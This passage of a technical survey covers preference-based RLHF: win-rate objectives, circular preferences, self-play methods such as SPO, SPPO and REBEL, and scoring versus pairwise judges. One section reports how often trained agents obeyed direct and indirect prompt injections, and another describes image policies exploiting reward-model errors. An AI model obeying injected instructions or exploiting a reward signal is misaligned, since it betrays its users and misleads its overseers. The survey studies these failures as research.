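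It may also be possible to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways of getting people to follow a chosen preference model: showing them the quantities the model uses, training them to apply the model, and changing the question they answer. The first is only a proof of concept, because computing those quantities requires the reward function that the feedback is supposed to reveal. The other two don't have this problem. Changing the question brought people's answers closer to either model, but the effect was significant only for particular models in particular settings.

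## What does the policy end up maximising, and what if preferences are circular?

Training a policy against a fixed reference maximises its average win rate against that reference across prompts. Ordinary RLHF maximises an average score. If judges' choices follow hidden scores, both goals favour the same answers, as long as nothing limits how far the policy can move. But if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can describe their choices, and a policy that beats one reference may lose to another.

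### Why measure a policy by its win rate?

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) use two conditions to prove that only one family of measures of a policy's quality is based on comparison data alone.

Preference-consistency applies when there is one prompt and the policy and the reference each always give one fixed answer. The measure must then be an increasing function $h$ of the probability that judges prefer the policy's answer to the reference's. Prevalence-consistency requires the value of a mixture of policies to be the weighted average of their values. For example, if a policy behaves like one policy 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its value must be 70% of the first one's value plus 30% of the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of references.

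Every policy is a mixture of policies that always give one answer, so its value has to be an average over single answers. The first condition supplies each term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \text{ref}}\big[\,h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big].$$

If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this quantity is the ordinary win rate. If $h$ converts the probability to log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, it is the policy's average reward minus the reference's, so RLHF belongs to the family. The DPO loss is not in the family, because a policy can lower that loss by ranking the stored pairs better while it starts to write bad answers that are not in any stored pair.

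The proof's result depends heavily on its conditions, and prevalence-consistency is disputable. A team that wants varied answers would not accept that a policy's value is just the average value of its answers. The proof also doesn't specify $h$, so it can't be used to decide whether to train on win probabilities or log-odds.

### When does the choice of reference matter?

Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of reference answer doesn't change which policy is best. An answer's chance of winning rises with its score, whatever the reference, so the highest-scoring answer has the best chance against every reference. The best policy always gives that answer. The choice of reference may matter if a KL penalty keeps the policy from putting all its probability on one answer.

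When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which answer scores best can depend on the reference, even if the preferences are not circular. Suppose judges prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. A beats both B and C, but a policy trained to beat C will learn to give B, because B beats C more often than A does. This is a risk whenever the reference is the starting model, since the policy soon moves away from it during training.

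### Why did direct win-rate optimisation fall short?

Zhang and Ranganath tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a dataset from the OpenAssistant project and Anthropic's *Helpful and Harmless* dataset. A trained judge, rather than people, compared pairs of answers to relabel the training data and later to measure each policy's win rate against the starting model, so the true preferences were known exactly.

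They trained policies with PPO, using three versions of $h$, four strengths of KL penalty and three evaluators. The evaluators were the judge itself, a second comparison model trained on its labels, and a reward model trained on the same labels. The table shows win rates over the starting model, averaged over the four penalties, for two versions of $h$:

| Evaluator during training | Win probability, Anthropic | Log-odds, Anthropic | Win probability, OpenAssistant | Log-odds, OpenAssistant |
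|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 61.3% | 49.0% | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| Second comparison model | 62.3% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Reward model | 63.0% | 64.6% | 54.7% | 62.8% |

Neither the exact judge nor the weakest penalty reliably gave the highest win rates, though in theory both should have. Of the 72 policies, 19 finished with win rates below 50% against the model they had started from.

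The best predictor of a policy's win rate was how low its training loss had fallen. The choice of evaluator, penalty or $h$ had no significant relation to win rate. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the objective was sound but optimisation fell short. That seems plausible, though a correlation doesn't show what made the optimisation hard. Noise may have contributed, since each update used a single reference answer, which a reward model doesn't need. Log-odds from a confident judge can also be very large, which would explain why log-odds did worst with the exact judge.

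Imitation is easier to optimise but can achieve less. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a model fine-tuned on the winners of comparisons between its own outputs beats the original model with probability 1/2 plus twice the variance of the answers' win rates. For the three apology notes, with win rates of 0.76, 0.57 and 0.35, that probability is 55%, whereas a model that always wrote the warm note would win 76% of the time.

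### What does self-play aim for?

When the reference is the policy itself, the win rate is always 1/2, so training can't improve it. The goal of self-play is instead a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

Suppose a user asks for a main course for a dinner with strangers, and the policy can suggest curry, pie or risotto. There are three equally large groups of judges. The first always prefers pie to curry, the second curry to risotto, and the third risotto to pie. Each group chooses at random between the other pairs. Overall, pie beats curry, curry beats risotto, and risotto beats pie, each two times in three, which forms a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

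No scores can represent these circular preferences, because pie would need a higher score than curry, curry a higher one than risotto, and risotto a higher one than pie. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives all three dishes the same score and predicts a 50% chance that either dish in a pair is preferred.

A fixed reference doesn't help either. A policy trained to beat curry learns to suggest pie, which loses to risotto, and one trained to beat pie learns to suggest risotto, which loses to curry. The minimax winner suggests each dish a third of the time. Against this mixture, any single dish wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one dish, 1/3 with another and 1/2 with itself. That averages to half, so nothing beats the mixture.

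Munos and colleagues use a population like this to show that a small change in group sizes can abruptly change which dish a reward model scores highest. Suppose the group that prefers pie to curry shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35% each. Curry now scores highest by a small margin, so a policy that maximises the score always suggests curry, although judges prefer pie to curry 65% of the time. If the first group were slightly larger than the others instead, the policy would always suggest pie. The minimax winner changes little between the two cases, and in the first it suggests curry and pie 35% of the time each and risotto 30% of the time.

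Munos and colleagues think this mixture reflects a divided population better than a single answer does. However, a minimax winner protects minorities only when preferences are circular. If there are two options and 51% of judges prefer the first, it always gives the first, just as a reward-maximising policy would. If a team can tell which group a user belongs to, giving each group its favourite answer would also work better than a mixture. And if a team trains a mixture but always serves the most probable answer, users see only that answer.

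### Why is one player enough?

Earlier methods looked for the minimax winner by training two policies against each other, which is often unstable and requires storing both. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one policy trained against itself is enough. Their method is called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

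Suppose both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule. Each faces an exact copy of itself, so both get the same win rates and take the same step. They are still identical after that step and, by the same reasoning, after every later one, so the second player is redundant.

The convergence theorem needs a learning rule with low regret. Regret, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, is how many more comparisons the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, would have won against the same $T$ opponents. In SPO, the opponents are the policy's own successive versions $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, and each version wins half its comparisons with itself. So for any rival policy $\pi$,

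$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi \succ \pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi_t \succ \pi_t) + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T} \;=\; \frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the rival's win rate against a policy that picks one of the $T$ versions at random. Under many standard learning rules, regret grows more slowly than $T$, so any advantage a rival has over this average policy shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. For the rule that Swamy and colleagues analyse, the advantage shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, it shrinks as $1/T$.

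The practical algorithm keeps a queue of the latest 10 to 100 trajectories. It compares each new trajectory with those in the queue, uses the new trajectory's win rate as its reward, and divides that reward equally among its steps. Dividing the reward equally doesn't change which policy is best. PPO or a similar algorithm then updates the policy.

The practical version also departs from the theorem by returning the policy that does best on validation data instead of the average policy. The queue only works if every trajectory attempts the same task. A language model needs at least two answers to each prompt, because an answer to one prompt can't be usefully compared with an answer to another.

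### How did SPO compare with a reward model?

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they kept retraining on new comparisons. This is a stronger baseline than the usual frozen reward model, and freezing it partway through training made it consistently worse. Both methods used the same policy learner, and all the preferences were simulated.

With circular preferences among three options, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while training with a reward model usually produced a policy that chose a single option. A second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. Each finishing position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions farther from the centre won. The minimax winner spreads its finishing positions evenly around a circle. The direction that SPO's robot favoured rotated around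 the centre during training, so it covered the directions evenly on average, but at any one time another policy could beat it.

When the preferences followed the simulator's reward, SPO matched the reward model or learned faster. This should have been the best case for the reward model, because a single reward function explained every preference.

The result changed when Swamy and colleagues reversed some verdicts at random. SPO then did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model fits many comparisons at once, so random errors partly cancel, while SPO uses each verdict directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that training a preference model during the run might help SPO match the reward model.

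In the last test, the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the final quarter of the run within a limit. SPO learned to earn quickly at first and then hold back, but the method with a reward model often failed. That model scored each step by the current state and action alone, so it couldn't give the same behaviour a high score early in the run and a low one later. A reward model that read the whole trajectory could have done so, which means the result is evidence only against step-by-step scoring.

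### How do Nash learning, SPPO and REBEL differ?

Munos and colleagues apply the same game to text. They call this Nash learning from human feedback because two copies of a minimax winner form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. They first train a preference model, which they expect to depend less on the mix of training data than a reward model does. In the dinner example, a dataset full of comparisons between pie and curry would raise the reward model's score for pie, but it wouldn't change a good estimate of how often pie beats curry.

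The main algorithm in "Nash Learning from Human Feedback", Nash-MD, trains the policy against a mixture of the current policy and the starting model. A KL penalty ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium.

SPPO, the method in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, is separate from SPO despite the similar name. It replaces PPO with a regression. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes several answers per prompt, an evaluator estimates each answer's win rate $\hat W(x,y)$ among them, and training minimises

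$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\big(\hat W(x,y) - \tfrac12\big)\Big]^2.$$

An answer that wins 80% of its comparisons should therefore become more likely by a factor of $e^{0.3\eta}$. SPPO sets a target for each answer separately, whereas DPO fixes only the gap between two answers.

SPPO doesn't train its own preference model, but it still depends on a learned evaluator. The win rates it trains on come from PairRM, an existing 0.4-billion-parameter network that compares two answers. With 60,000 prompts, SPPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 to 28.5%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's to 38.8%. Both win rates rose by more than 11 points.

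Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, regress on differences. For two answers to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\Big[\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\Big) - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\Big]^2.$$

The exact update includes a normalising constant for each prompt. SPPO approximates it with 1/2, while REBEL cancels it by subtraction. REBEL needs neither a critic nor clipping. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with REBEL beat human-written summaries 70.2% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 67.4% for PPO, although the REBEL model had moved slightly further from the starting model than the PPO model had.

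The algorithm can handle circular preferences if win rates replace the rewards. But Gao and colleagues used scores in their language-model and image experiments, so their results don't test that version.

| Method | Opponent | Policy update | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Recent outputs of the policy | Standard reinforcement learning on win rates | Simulated verdicts, no learned evaluator |
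| Nash-MD | Mixture of current policy and starting model | Policy gradient with a KL penalty | Preference model trained for the purpose |
| SPPO | Current policy, frozen for each round | Regression on each answer's win rate | Ready-made preference model |
| REBEL | Second answer to the same prompt | Regression on the difference in reward | Reward model |

SPPO has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so after several rounds the policy may write answers that PairRM judges inaccurately. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds such a penalty to SPPO's loss. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for the Mistral model, from 38.8% to 43.7% for the Llama model and from 50.5% to 51.8% for a small Gemma model. Using KL divergence in the usual direction as the penalty raised the raw win rate, while using the opposite direction, which penalises dropping answers the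 starting model would give, made answers shorter. The Mistral model did best with both penalties.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, traced another problem to PairRM, which often gives extreme win rates to pairs of answers that mean nearly the same thing. Their method multiplies the win rate's distance from 1/2 by one minus the similarity of the answers, so a win rate of 0.95 between answers with a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.545. The method also pushes the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart. The Llama model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 47.5%. The correction could do harm where small differences matter, such as when two solutions to a sum differ only in one wrong digit.

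### Does the final policy converge, or only the average?

The theorems for SPO and SPPO concern the average of all the policies produced during training. The final policy can behave quite differently. Suppose the dinner policy suggests curry slightly too often. Pie then wins more than half its comparisons, so its probability rises. More pie favours risotto, and more risotto favours curry again. The policy cycles around the even mixture without settling on it.

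With the exact multiplicative update and a learning rate of 1, a policy that starts near the mixture circles it once in about 65 updates and ends up about 35% farther from it. A smaller learning rate slows the outward drift but doesn't reverse it.

The average over many circles is still close to the mixture, but deploying it means storing every version of the policy and picking one at random for each prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, consider that impractical for language models. They compare how many updates different algorithms need to bring a policy within a gap $\delta$ of the minimax winner, ignoring constants and minor factors:

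| Algorithm | Updates needed | Which policy gets there |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | $1/\delta^2$ | Average |
| ONPO | $1/\delta$ | Average |
| MPO | $1/\delta^2$ | Last |
| EGPO | $1/\delta$ | Last |
| OMWU | $\log(1/\delta)$ | Last |

The usual way to make the last policy converge is to penalise it for moving away from the starting model, because the penalty pulls the policy back towards that model at every step. Nash-MD and RSPO are both guaranteed to converge, but only to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, which is not exactly the minimax winner of the original game.

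Chen and colleagues analyse Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Update (OMWU), which needs no penalty. It takes a trial step using the previous win rates, measures the win rates against the trial policy, and then takes the real step from its original position. Looking ahead counteracts the circling. After an initial period that can be long, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update.

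This holds only if some minimax winner gives every possible answer a positive probability. Each answer must then win exactly half its comparisons with that policy, because otherwise the policy could do better by dropping the answers that lose. The three dishes meet this condition. But a language model can write gibberish, which doesn't win half the time against good answers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to language models.

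Most of these results also assume exact win rates, but in training the algorithm gets verdicts only on the answers it has sampled. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}(T^{-1/4})$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) proves that the last policy can converge with such limited feedback in a broad class of games. The error shrinks at the rate in the title, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

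Tiapkin and colleagues analyse policies that share parameters across answers, which is closer to how language models learn. They prove that the last policy of their self-play gradient converges with high probability, but their analysis also points to possible instability. Their remedy, Nash Prox, keeps the policy near a recent version of itself and periodically replaces that version with a newer one. They have also used it on language models.

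### How often are real preferences circular?

If a judge compares each pair of three answers only once, a cycle in the verdicts doesn't prove that preferences are circular. When the answers are equally good and the judge tosses a coin for each pair, the verdicts form a cycle a quarter of the time, even though every win probability is 1/2. A minimax winner differs from an ordinary best answer only when the win probabilities form a cycle.

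Most available figures are for single verdicts by language models. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, verdicts formed cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found inconsistent triples in 10.8% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge. These rates are well below a quarter but too high to ignore, and they don't separate noise from real cycles.

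Real cycles can arise when a judge or a population mixes several consistent orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains a single model's cycles this way. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes cycles to near ties, matters of taste and disagreement between groups of annotators. Its data-cleaning pipeline corrects the conflicting labels or gives them less weight. That makes sense for near ties, but it discards information when groups really disagree.

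A preference model can represent circular preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one kind that gives each answer several numbers instead of one score and compares answers with a rule whose result changes sign when the two swap places. For example, if answers are positions on a clock face and each beats those up to half a turn ahead, then 12 beats 4, 4 beats 8 and 8 beats 12. To test such a model, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) had to build cycles artificially, by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness from one pair to the next. The tests used datasets of 216 to 363 examples each and showed that the model can learn cycles, but they did not measure how common cycles are.

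*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if preferences are random, the chance of having no cycle falls exponentially with the number of answers, so some cycle is almost certain when there are enough of them. But one of its bounds guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle only when there are about 6,400 answers. Real preferences are also far from random, since most people reject the same bad answers.

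The largest body of evidence on whether people's collective preferences are circular comes from elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a circular majority in any of them. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* found that samples from German, French and American election surveys rarely produced cycles. But voters choose among a few parties, often along a single left-right line, while answers to an open-ended prompt can differ in many more ways.

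The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when preferences aren't circular. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' scores predicted, probably because people focus on the few details in which similar answers differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. The effect was stronger when answers were worded and formatted alike, so scores may also understate the differences between the answers compared in self-play, which come from one policy.

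Most cycles would not change the minimax winner. If one answer beats all the others, the minimax winner always gives that answer, even if the rest form cycles. It becomes a mixture of answers only when there is a cycle among the best ones, and none of these studies measures how often that happens.

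## Does comparing work better than scoring with a reward model?

If circular preferences rarely decide which answer is best, scores can express nearly everything a policy needs to learn. The case for comparing then depends on how well the trained policies perform, and the results so far are hard to interpret. In the *Writing-Zero* experiments, policies trained with a pairwise judge wrote about as well as those trained with a reward model, but the two evaluators were trained on very different amounts of data. In simulation, SPO performed about as well as a reward model when all the verdicts were correct, but their performance differed when some were wrong.

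### What must a fair test hold equal?

Ideally, a test would have the same network judge the same outputs both by scoring them and by comparing them. If it uses two networks, they should at least match in size and training data. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories, then used each judge to train story-writing policies with online DPO. A line fitted to the results shows a gain of 136 Elo points per doubling of judge size for judges that answered immediately, and 116 for judges that reasoned first. A 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge peaked at 1,719 Elo, almost level with the 1,736 of a policy twice its size with a 4-billion-parameter judge. If a study tests a large pairwise judge against a small reward model, readers could easily mistake the effect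 of judge size for a benefit of comparing.

Both methods should also get the same number of evaluator calls, or the same computing time. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 calls, while scoring each answer once takes eight. With 28 calls, a judge whose scores vary from call to call could score each answer three times and average the results. Both methods must also use the same policy optimiser and rescale the signal in the same way.

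Finally, the measure of success has to be independent of the training signal. Raychev and colleagues trained all their judges on the verdicts of one 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, then used that same judge to rate the policies. In seven of eight settings, it rated policies higher when they were trained with judges that answered immediately than with judges that reasoned first. But the 32-billion-parameter judge also answers immediately, so it may share the preferences of the judges that do the same. When a different Qwen judge compared outputs from two of the settings, it preferred those from the policies trained with immediate answers in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The Elo gains from larger judges also come from the 32-billion-parameter judge's ratings.

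### One reward model used in two ways

Image generators trained with GRPO tend to develop visual flaws. With the reward model UnifiedReward, scores keep rising while the pictures turn unnaturally dark. With another, HPSv2, colours become oversaturated and quality collapses after about 160 training steps. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in FLUX.1-dev. The policy produced eight images for each prompt, and a separate preference model compared every pair. Each image's reward was its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won.

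That set-up changes both the evaluator and the form of the signal, so the team also ran a version that kept UnifiedReward. UnifiedReward scored the eight images, and the team used the scores to pick the winner of each pair, then rewarded each image with its win rate. The network, the number of calls and the optimiser stayed the same.

| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
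|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the preference model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

None of these measures was used as a training signal. UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether an image shows what the prompt asked for. Gemini's verdicts matched those of the majority of human annotators in 83% of 400 test cases. GenEval is an older benchmark that checks properties such as the number, colour and position of objects. The last two columns show scores from networks that rate image quality.

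Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, so part of the benefit comes from the relative objective, not just a better evaluator. But on UniGenBench, the conversion accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points by which the full method beat training on the raw scores. On GenEval, it accounts for 0.85 of the 3.25 points. The rest appeared only when the preference model replaced UnifiedReward. The results don't include the spread between training runs, so the 0.70-point difference could be partly chance. The only evidence on the drift is sample images.

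The larger gain is fairly robust to errors in the preference model. When Wang and colleagues reversed a random tenth of its judgments, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. However, the preference model needed more calls and more time than UnifiedReward. Each training step took 112 comparisons and 7 seconds of judging, against 32 scores and 3 seconds for UnifiedReward. With 16 images per prompt, each step took 480 comparisons and 22 seconds, against 64 scores and 5 seconds.

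### What does dividing by the standard deviation do?

Wang and colleagues blame the drift on GRPO's normalisation. Suppose four pictures for the same prompt score 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.011, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same advantages. If the gaps of 0.01 reflect only noise, or a slight bias towards dark pictures, they still affect the policy as much as real differences in quality would.

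This explains why scoring can go wrong, but not why win rates help, because the method also divides win rates by their standard deviation. The four pictures have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again normalise to −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

Converting scores to win rates changes the advantages only when the scores are unevenly spaced. If the best picture scored 3.40 instead of 3.13, its advantage would be 1.73 with scores but still 1.34 with win rates. In a group of eight, win rates lower the largest possible advantage from 2.65 to 1.53. An image that the reward model greatly overrates therefore gets less reinforcement, which may be why the drift weakened.

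Converting scores to win rates doesn't remove a consistent bias. If UnifiedReward always scores the darker of two similar pictures slightly higher, the darker one wins every comparison. Not dividing by the standard deviation would be a more direct way to avoid amplifying small score differences, since nearly equal scores would then give advantages close to zero. Wang and colleagues object that smaller advantages only slow the policy down and don't stop it from exploiting errors in the scores. They are right, but win rates computed from the same scores don't stop it either.

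### One judge asked two questions

The safety experiments with tool-using agents in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* come closer to a fair test. Both versions used GPT-4o as the judge and GRPO as the optimiser, and their prompts gave the same instructions about when an agent should refuse. The judge compared two records of the agent's behaviour in one version and labelled each record as appropriate or inappropriate in the other. With four records per task, comparing took six calls to the judge and labelling took four. Fixed rules decided the final results on one benchmark and GPT-4.1 graded the other, so the final measures did not depend on GPT-4o.

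The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy, once with labels and seven times with comparisons. In the table, an injection is a malicious instruction that an attacker places in the user's prompt (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect).

| Measure | Labels, one run | Comparisons, main run | Comparisons, range over seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 79% | 87% | 75–94% |
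| Harm score on harmful tasks | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Harm score when the agent did not refuse | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.42–0.59 |
| Score on harmless tasks it did not refuse | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Direct injections obeyed | 51% | 42% | 29–56% |
| Indirect injections obeyed | 44% | 33% | 25–43% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 89% | 84% | 84–95% |

The main comparison run did better than the run with labels on every row but the last. The last column makes this less impressive, since refusal rates ranged from 75% to 94% across runs with identical training. The run with labels falls outside the range in that column on three rows, each time doing worse, but by only one or two points.

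If the two methods worked equally well, the run with labels would have about a one-in-eight chance of being the worst of the eight runs on each measure, so it should be worst on about one of the ten measures in the full results. It was worst on three, which suggests that comparing works better, but this is not conclusive because several of the measures overlap.

The labels were also coarse, only yes or no. If all four records in a group got the same label, the policy would train only on the reward's format and length terms, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would make even trivial differences in those terms count as much as large ones. A score from 1 to 10 would separate more records. Huang and colleagues used such a score, but it trained worse policies than comparisons with GPT-4o's answer did. Adding a list of criteria for each prompt closed the gap.

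Comparisons can also provide too little information. In the safety experiments, the judge declared a tie for about half the pairs at the start of training and about three quarters later on.

### Do judges score more accurately than they compare?

He and colleagues think comparing wastes what a language model knows, because a bare preference leaves out how much better the preferred answer is. They tested ten models as judges on pairs from three datasets with human preferences, covering Reddit summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model scored the answers separately and also compared them. The scores agreed with people more often in all 28 combinations of model and dataset that gave usable results. Three of the stronger judges show the pattern:

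| Judge | Summaries, scoring / comparing | Helpfulness, scoring / comparing | Harmlessness, scoring / comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 75.0% / 71.4% | 73.3% / 71.2% | 73.9% / 67.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.3% / 72.8% | 74.3% / 68.1% | 81.6% / 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% / 72.9% | 73.8% / 73.7% | 79.1% / 55.6% |

This test uses the same evaluator for both methods and covers many models. It probably puts comparing at a disadvantage, though, because the judges saw each pair in both orders and their accuracy was averaged over the two. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first on a close pair therefore gets 50% accuracy on that pair. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders, much as Guo and colleagues did, could still give a usable signal from the same two calls.

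Yu found the opposite with descriptions of a landing game, so the result seems to depend on the task and the prompt. The argument about lost information applies only when the judge reports just which option is better, without a probability or a strength of preference.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap in favour of scoring. The study used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for each question. Its best judge is a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and estimates whether an answer meets a given criterion. Adding up the estimates for all the criteria gives the answer's score.

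When two answers had different rubric scores, the probe scored the better one higher in 92.4% of cases on a general dataset and 88.8% on a science dataset. Rubric-RM, a pairwise judge with 4 or 8 billion parameters, was right in at best 57.5% and 67.0% of cases, even excluding its many outputs without a readable verdict.

This gap probably comes mostly from a difference in training. The probe learned from GPT-4o's labels on other questions in the same two datasets, and GPT-4o's labels also defined the correct answers in the test. Xie and colleagues used Rubric-RM without this training. A comparison with matched training would fit a probe to pairs of answers.

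In their results on the science dataset, the same 1.7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the two kinds of error) of 0.44 when it wrote out its verdict on each criterion. Reading its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave 0.45, and the probe gave 0.84. All three methods score single answers, so how the judgment was extracted made a bigger difference here than the choice between scoring and comparing did in most of the tables above.

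Scoring has one advantage over comparing: a judge that marks each criterion separately shows which requirements an answer missed. A preference between two answers doesn't reveal this, however well the pairwise judge is trained, whereas the marks for both answers are enough to work out which is better overall.

### Does a more accurate evaluator train a better policy?

Accuracy on stored pairs would be a cheap substitute for training runs if the best judge always produced the best policy. It doesn't. Xie and colleagues used several of their judges as reward models in GRPO, with the same 4-billion-parameter policy and the same science questions each time:

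| Judge used in training | F1 score on stored answers | Policy's final rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion parameters | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion parameters | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion parameters | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate probe trained the worst policy, possibly because the larger probes scored many of the policy's answers close to the maximum, which left GRPO with little difference to learn from within a group. The gap between the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and the written verdicts is the smallest worth noting, because GPT-4o graded the final policies and had also labelled the probes' training data. Judging took 2.3 hours with that probe and 25 hours with written verdicts, so scoring can be very fast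 when it requires no generated text. None of these runs used a pairwise judge.

A more accurate pairwise judge can also produce a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training. The version that was right 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later version that was right 82.3% of the time, at least according to their 32-billion-parameter judge.

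So the agreement figures from He and colleagues can't show whether it is better to train on scores or comparisons. The team also trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen policies, using either scores or preferences from Qwen2-72B. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each policy's answers to those of the starting model, averaged over three runs. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score. SLiC, like DPO and IPO, is a loss on pairs of answers.

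| Method | Signal | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Comparisons | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| Online IPO | Comparisons | 76.3% | 79.7% | 84.9% |
| Online SLiC | Comparisons | 78.3% | 90.9% | 84.0% |
| PPO | Scores | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | Scores | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Direct Advantage Regression | Scores | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

Direct Advantage Regression, the paper's own method, came first on all three tasks, and the methods that used scores needed three to five times fewer judgments than those that used comparisons. But each method also used a different optimiser. On summaries, the three methods that learned from scores range from 65.9% to 98.3%, so the optimiser clearly matters a great deal. RLOO, a more ordinary policy gradient method that learned from scores, beat the best comparison-based method by 1.7 points on summaries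 but trailed it by 2.6 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness.

It is also doubtful that the size of the scores explains the method's success. Direct Advantage Regression trains the policy to imitate its own answers, each with the weight

$$w(x,y) = \Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \exp\Big(\frac{A(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $A$ is the normalised advantage. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ penalise moving away from the starting model and from $\pi_t$. On the helpfulness task, He and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha+\beta = 0.05$ and a cap of 20 on the weights.

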